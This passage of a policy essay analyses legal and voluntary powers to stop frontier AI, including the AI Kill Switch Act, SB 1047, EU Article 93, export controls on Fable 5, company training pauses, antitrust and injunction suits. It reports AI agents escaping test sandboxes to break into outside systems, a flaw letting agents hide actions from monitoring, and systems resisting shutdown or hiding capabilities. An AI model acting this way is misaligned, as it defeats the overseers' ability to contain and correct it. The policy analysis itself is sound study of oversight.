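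Legislators can grant any of these powers without the others. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a bill at the other extreme, H.R. 10538. The bill would forbid anyone to train, modify or release new systems above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. The most detailed proposal for a shutdown power falls between the two in strictness.

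### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a duty to keep a shutdown capability and a power to order its use, but no power to block releases. These details come from the 13 July draft that Representative Ted Lieu published.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it offers such a system to others over the internet and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so officials could widen or narrow the law's scope without a new vote in Congress.

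The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. It does not mention stopping a training run, so it would largely preserve developers' freedom to train models. The rules are due 90 days after enactment, but the voluntary standards that would advise companies on how to shut a system down are not due until 180 days after.

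The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
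- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. An office agent that deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood a request to tidy a folder has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill's examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights, are more alarming, but they do not limit the definition.

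The list covers misuse less well. If a criminal persuades a model to help design a pathogen, the model may be doing what its user asked, without hiding anything. Officials would then have to argue that the developer never intended the criminal's goal, or wait until people died.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The department could tell a company to slow a model down, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version before ordering a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress, though with no deadline for doing so.

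A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. The bill doesn't stop the court from suspending the order while it considers the case, but it doesn't require a quick ruling.

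Fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would ruin it within weeks. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time. The more serious threat to such a company is that the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

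The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, four months after Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November and elected Lieu to their House leadership, but a Republican president could still veto it.

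### Why the July break-in might not count

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that incident. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The bill also covers companies based on the systems they offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, concluded that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law.

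The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which hardly describes agents loose on the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on those words. The bill might also have covered a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had apparently reached customers days earlier. Congress could remove most of the doubt by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

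Even with better wording, officials could not have known whom to order until OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is far too long for an emergency power that depends on such reports.

### Earlier and foreign models

California came close to adopting a shutdown duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping both the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off customers who were training such models.

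SB 1047 would have applied at an earlier stage of development than the federal bill, covering even an unreleased prototype. But it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge to order one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

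The European Union instead relies on control of its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can tell a provider to comply with those duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it from the market. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the top American penalty.

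Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which is usually a harsher step, though any decision must still be necessary, appropriate and proportionate. A withdrawal affects only the European market, so the same model could keep running in California. The Commission also could not stop a dangerous training run there.

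The AI Act also requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that the act does not say who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. This criticism is fair to the stop-button rule but too harsh on the act as a whole, since Article 93 names an authority. He is right that the act does not say when operation may resume.

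### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5

The United States government has already forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, without any law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with added safeguards that diverted risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone within hours.

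The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters are fairly common for chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the text, which Bloomberg obtained. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It did not explain why a rule about particular countries justified excluding nationals of others, such as Canada and France.

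Another reason to doubt the order's legal basis is that Fable's users receive only answers, not the weights or source code. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

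The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests it could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. He considers the authority plausible, but points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department dropped the controls.

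The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon, also a major investor in Anthropic.

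Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account, saying the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

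The controls lasted 18 days. The department first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access resumed the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, these included working with officials on security for future models, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

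Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had ordered a stop to a released model and then, in effect, licensed its re-release, in the same month that the president declined in an executive order to create a licensing system. The table compares the powers.

| Measure | Who can order a stop | What must come first | End date or restart terms |
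|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security secretary | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, if the attorney general sues | A violation of the statute | For the court to decide |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A judgement that the step is necessary and appropriate | None fixed, but a provider can offer binding commitments |
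| Export controls on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | A letter saying that the company needs a licence | None in advance; the two sides negotiated |

### States and the federal government

If Congress creates a federal shutdown power, it must also decide what states may still do. The main bill on that question is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so states could not set stricter rules than federal law in those areas.

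Trahan changed direction on 19 November 2026, when she published an outline under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might proceed without him. Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text matching the outline by 26 November, so the version with the ceiling was still the only one formally before Congress.

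Shutdown duties are not among the three fields that Broadband Breakfast lists, so California might be able to revive SB 1047's shutdown duty even under the original bill, as long as the duty did not conflict with other federal law. A federal minimum that states can exceed works well for this kind of duty, since a developer that meets the strictest state's standard also meets all the others.

Letting states set more protective rules than federal law works much less well for shutdown orders. If California could order a company to switch off a model that runs on servers in Texas, customers in Ohio would lose it too, although they never voted for California's officials. Calling an easier shutdown "more protective" is also misleading, because a shutdown protects some people but cuts others off from a service they need. Congress has a good case for letting states require that developers be able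 to shut a model down, while reserving nationwide shutdown orders for a federal authority.

### What a legal stop requires

Perez argues that picturing a shutdown as a switch obscures most of what stopping a model involves. He asks four questions about any stop: what people can physically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic clearly could switch the model off, but the two sides disagreed on the other three questions, and the law did not settle them.

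His simplest example is an escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing a marked button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The button worked and anyone was allowed to press it, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. By contrast, stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained staff must shut it down in a set order. Stopping one train affects others on the line.

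AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent may be halfway through moving a hospital's records when its developer stops it, or may be running on several companies' systems at once. It may also resist being shut down. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that a system must never disobey a shutdown command. However large the penalty for disobeying, some reward for finishing the task could exceed it. To express that rule, a designer would have to rank obedience above every other goal. Regulators should therefore also want controls that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as the ability to revoke its passwords or cut its computing power.

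Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents in a public database of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where people could have stopped it in principle, they mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, and the technical ability in cases involving robots, vehicles and autonomous agents.

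This doesn't measure how well stops work, because a system halted in time may never cause the harm that would put it in the database. Still, the difference between the two groups matters for the AI Kill Switch Act, because the incidents the Act lists mostly involve systems acting on their own, where Perez found technical ability lacking. For those dangers, the duty to keep a shutdown capability may do more good than the power to order its use, which attracts nearly all the controversy.

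The bill covers only large AI providers. Perez wants a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. These measures would reach agents that had spread beyond their developer's servers, but they would also let officials interrupt many more businesses, most of which had done nothing wrong.

### The bill under the proportionality test

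An American court would start with the level of scrutiny, but the proportionality test still helps identify the bill's weak points. The bill's aim, preventing deaths and large-scale damage, is clearly legitimate. The bill is also suitable, since a company that can stop its model is somewhat safer than one that cannot. It would do nothing about downloaded copies, and Rep. Ted Lieu said that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, according to an article posted by his office. Suitability requires only some progress toward the aim, so the bill meets that requirement despite this gap.

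Necessity is harder to judge. Voluntary standards would burden companies less than a binding duty to keep the ability to halt a model, but would work equally well only if every company followed them. There is reason to doubt that they all would, since Perez found that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Officials could also ask companies to act instead of ordering them to. That worked in June, when the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. By Sacks's account, asking failed with Anthropic, so a government could reasonably argue that it needs the power to issue orders in reserve.

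The result of balancing depends on how the bill is used. The values below are assumptions. We give the competing interests equal abstract weights and assume that the developer and its customers are certain to suffer a loss.

| Measure | Interference | Harm without it | Evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Light (1) | Serious (4) | Plausible (1/2) | 1/2 |
| One-week suspension of a model | Moderate (2) | Serious (4) | Plausible (1/2) | 1 |
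| Three-month suspension, no new evidence | Serious (4) | Serious (4) | Plausible (1/2) | 2 |
| Three-month suspension, danger confirmed | Serious (4) | Serious (4) | Reliable (1) | 1 |
| Full shutdown because an agent deleted files | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | Reliable (1) | 2 |
| Disabling the agent's ability to delete files | Light (1) | Moderate (2) | Reliable (1) | 1/2 |

The duty passes easily, but whether an order passes depends on its severity, its duration and the quality of the evidence. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, which deals with the deleted files because officials would have to choose the milder remedy. This requirement handles duration badly, because a suspension that is justified in its first week can become disproportionate without a new order as customers' losses mount and the evidence stays the same.

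The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but it does not require the secretary to weigh how the order itself would affect hospitals or firms that use the model. It mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only as a factor in writing the rules on shutdown capability. A court might interpret "proportionate" to cover these effects, but Congress could easily add them to the section on emergency orders.

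### Would officials misuse it, or find it useless?

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use its powers immediately in a cyber emergency and far more likely to use them wrongly. He adds that a legal standard can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies may meet it and then stop trying to do better. He also worries that the bill would hold back American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and that a government switch for communications technology threatens free speech.

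The sponsors reply that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a way to slow or stop systems that could cause a catastrophe. Lieu said in a press release that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Moran argued that AI development should continue but people must be able to control what they build.

Thierer's point about emergencies is partly right. In July, the government would not have known whom to send a shutdown order to until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. But the Fable order took effect within hours, so the government can act fast when it knows who runs the model. A fast order can still be mistaken, and it is far from clear that stopping Fable prevented any attack.

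His worry about a false baseline is more persuasive for safety plans and tests, where companies can compete to be more thorough, than for the ability to shut a model down. If no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a running model, there is little competition on this point that a legal minimum could weaken.

The most serious objection to these powers is that officials could misuse them, and the Fable episode supports it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but nobody could rule it out under the procedure they used.

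However, Thierer compares the bill with having no kill switch, even though the government has already used one. The bill would at least require a finding, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a chance of judicial review. But it would not replace export controls, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use them to stop a model by confidential letter. To reduce the risk of misuse, Congress would have to make the new law the only way to stop a model for safety reasons, or impose the same safeguards on every other way of doing so.

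### Which safeguards matter most

A short time limit would improve the bill more than any other change. An order might lapse after ten days, for example, unless the secretary renewed it with fresh evidence. Officials could then act on a plausible danger without waiting for proof, but they could not extend a temporary stop indefinitely by doing nothing. A lasting danger would justify renewal, but officials would have to decide each time whether a milder measure was now enough.

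The standard of evidence for an order should rise with time. A credible technical report could support the original order, but a renewal would need tests that other experts had repeated. The central question in the Fable dispute was whether a bypass exposed dangerous abilities or a few trivial flaws, and independent evaluators with access to the model might have settled it in days. Shortly before the order in that case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Officials could share the details of an attack with assessors who have security clearance without making them public.

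Restart conditions deserve more attention. If the government doesn't specify at the start what would end an order, it can keep adding demands, and a company that loses customers every day will probably agree to them. Anthropic fixed the demonstrated bypass, but it also made commitments about future models, which had little to do with the reason for the stop. Those commitments may have been sensible, but a written condition, such as blocking a specified attack in repeated tests, would have let the company and the public distinguish safety requirements from bargaining demands. Perez gives the government some credit for restoring access in stages and on the basis of evidence, which current laws almost never provide for.

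Judicial review is essential against a vindictive official but too slow to be the main safeguard. The bill gives a company 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, while the Fable controls ended after 18 days. Reconsideration by the secretary is quicker, but it requires the person who issued the order to admit a mistake. A judge or an independent panel could check the evidence within a few days of each order and again at every renewal. The order would stay in force during the check, because wrongly withholding one product for a week usually does less harm than letting a dangerous system run for a week.

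## Pauses by company choice, joint agreement or court order

Most pauses in AI development in 2026 happened without an order from any public official. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and campaigners have since asked courts for much longer pauses. The justification a pause needs depends on who imposes it. A company that halts its own training run is exercising its freedom, so no court will ask whether the halt was proportionate. Rivals that agree to stop together may break competition law. A judge can order a company to stop only if someone shows that the company has committed a legal wrong or is about to.

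### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI paused work three times between July and September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer pauses, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports the September pause, the broadest of the three.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
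|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face break-in | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different for each workload | OpenAI finds the workload safe |
| Announced 18 August | The break-in, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
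| September | An agent got round limits on internet access during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | The gap is closed and the system passes further attack tests |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept a good deal running during the August pause, including smaller training runs that it used to study its models' behaviour. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Customers kept their service because the pause covered training and not the models already in use, as the technology site tbreak pointed out.

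Anthropic also had incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This pause was longer than OpenAI's in September but covered much less.

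OpenAI's August post also set a deadline for emergencies. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they must pause the run immediately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion over whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

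OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it directed teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so other organisations benefited from the pause.

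The test results suggest that OpenAI restarted too early in August. It had already hardened its environments by then, but agents could still escape them in September. Outsiders also have little reason to trust the October restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

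Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". This is a bit harsh, because the pauses stopped real work and OpenAI said they had cost it a great deal. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided itself whether it had met them.

### Promises to pause

A company can limit its future choices by promising to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

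There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But the promise now lapses in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to skip safeguards. Anthropic still paused some work in the summer after dropping the pledge, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a rule about when it must pause.

Most other companies had promised even less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not specify who had the final say or a veto. Several measured risk relative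 to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

The scores are based on written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would score badly, though anyone can check whether a framework uses "will" or "may".

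California's SB 53 gives companies another reason to be vague about pausing. A large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It can reduce that risk by promising only to consider a pause, since such a promise is hard to break. Legislators could remove this advantage by requiring each framework to name the conditions for a pause and the person who decides.

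### Why rivals keep going

Suppose the developer of Alder has one rival, which is training a model called Birch. Each company can pause or continue. The made-up numbers show how much each company values the outcome, with Alder's developer listed first.

| | Birch's developer pauses | Birch's developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder's developer continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

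If Birch's developer pauses, Alder's developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch's developer continues, Alder's developer gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Alder's developer therefore does better by continuing whatever its rival does. The same is true for Birch's developer, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a type of collective-action problem.

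A penalty for continuing can change the result. If the penalty is 2 points, a company that continues gets 2 instead of 4 when its rival pauses, and −1 instead of 1 when its rival continues. Pausing is then the better choice in both cases. The companies could create the penalty by contract, if competition law let them enforce it, or a legislature could impose it.

The payoffs in the table are for companies that would each rather win the race than share a safe pause. A company that seriously feared extinction might value a lone lead at only 2. It would then pause only if it were sure that its rival had paused, so two such companies would need reliable inspections more than penalties. Executives who say publicly that the pace is too fast describe something like this second case, but their spending fits the first better. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic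 entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs revenue from new models, which makes a pause more expensive.

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, it published a post that called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can consistently support a pause that binds every developer while refusing to pause alone.

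Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and say that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". This is too strong, because OpenAI's agents caused the July break-in, and a pause by OpenAI would have prevented it even if every competitor had carried on. A pause by one company does much less to reduce the danger that some company builds a model nobody can control.

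### Calls for a joint slowdown

SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for a slowdown. Employees can embarrass a company or leave it, but they cannot make commitments on its behalf.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) summarise it as a call for the industry to slow capability development until safety and alignment research can catch up. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis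 Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

These statements included no training limit, date or penalty, so each company's incentives stayed much the same. The evaluators could matter more, because a company that fears its rivals are secretly racing needs someone with inside access to check. Even then, the arrangement would cover only participating companies. Amodei himself wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and he considered the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

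Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already objected to this way of thinking in August. In a post quoted in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), he wrote that it "seems inherently problematic" to claim that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. He has a commercial interest in catching up with the leaders, but his objection is sound against a private pact, because leading companies that set the pace also decide how fast anyone else may approach them.

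At the end of September, President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls and external evaluators and auditors, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. No court can enforce the accord, and its published terms include no call to slow down. The meetings could build some trust between the companies, but antitrust lawyers worry about meetings between competitors.

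### When an agreement to pause breaks the law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between rivals to hold back better products could easily qualify, because customers would pay the same and get less. Within nine days of Amodei's essay, AI users filed a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this may have harmed paid subscribers. In November a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not establish that the companies had agreed to anything.

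An agreement will probably be difficult to prove. Companies that slow down separately do not break this law, even if each hopes that the others will follow. Publicly praising a competitor's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Private messages in which companies agreed on dates or limits on computing power would be much stronger.

If the users prove an agreement, a safety motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the law presumes competition serves the public and that anyone who wants an exception for dangerous products must ask Congress. AI companies could answer that they would be limiting a dangerous activity rather than price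 competition. A court might accept this for a narrow rule, such as one against testing hacking agents on the open internet, but a general slowdown would look far more like the engineers' ban.

A legislature may therefore be able to impose a pause that companies could not lawfully agree on among themselves, even if both have the same reasons. One reason for the difference is that voters can replace legislators who slow down an industry for bad reasons, while customers have no such power over the members of a cartel. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a statute that binds them all, which would give them a joint pause without a private agreement.

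### Asking a court to stop development

Four nonprofits took a different route on 12 November 2026, when they asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that, despite its name, covers unlawful business practices of almost any kind. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

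- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, or a superintelligence beyond that;
- putting advanced systems into use despite catastrophic risks;
- putting systems into use that break into other people's computers;
- putting systems into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

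The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. They want an immediate injunction banning each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best current model. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The complaint mixes well-established facts, disputed ones and untested legal claims.

| Claim in the complaint | How well established it is |
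|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and hacked another company's platform | OpenAI and outside investigators agree on this |
| AI agents tried to hack a university library and got into an Australian health database without authorisation | The complaint cites press reports; no court has made findings |
| Executives have warned that AI could destroy humanity | They said so publicly, but their statements do not prove that the danger is real |
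| The companies have no reliable way to control their systems | An allegation, though the incidents of 2026 give it some support |
| Developing superintelligence is unlawful | A legal theory that the court has yet to consider |

The executives' statements vary in value as evidence. In 2015 Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he added a quip about great companies in the meantime. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is a personal judgement. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 10 November, which the complaint also cites, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from investors, so this one is not a much firmer forecast than the executives' statements.

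The hacking claims have the clearest legal basis, because breaking into computers is already illegal. The complaint also cites a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. But a judge could deal with hacking by ordering better isolation or limits on internet access. Courts normally limit an injunction to what is needed to address the wrong, much like the necessity step of the proportionality test. A ban on all more capable models goes much further than hacking requires.

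The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence fit the requested ban better. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the argument that risks will grow as companies rely on their own models to develop future ones. However, no California statute expressly forbids either activity. The nonprofits infer a prohibition from nuisance law and the state's policy of promoting safe development. The companies will probably answer that the legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban.

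The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property, which California has required of private plaintiffs under this statute since 2004. They may be able to meet this requirement, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to count staff time it had diverted to fighting the practice it was challenging.

If the plaintiffs won, the injunction would solve part of the collective-action problem, because it would bind five rivals at once without an agreement between them. It would not bind developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China. It would also freeze the current ranking, since a company with a weaker model could not catch up with the leader.

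Florida has asked for a milder restriction than a freeze. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June. He accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of harming children, for example by offering guidance on self-harm. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such an order would let OpenAI keep training models. But the alleged harm came from a chatbot already on sale, so Florida will have to explain why supervising the development of new models is a suitable remedy.

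OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The second argument is stronger, because an order against one developer leaves it paused while its rivals continue, which is its worst outcome in the payoff table. The first is weaker because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, while Florida's request was still before the judge. Eight other states sued OpenAI that month, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so the order could easily become an indefinite ban.

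### Should outsiders hold the power to stop?

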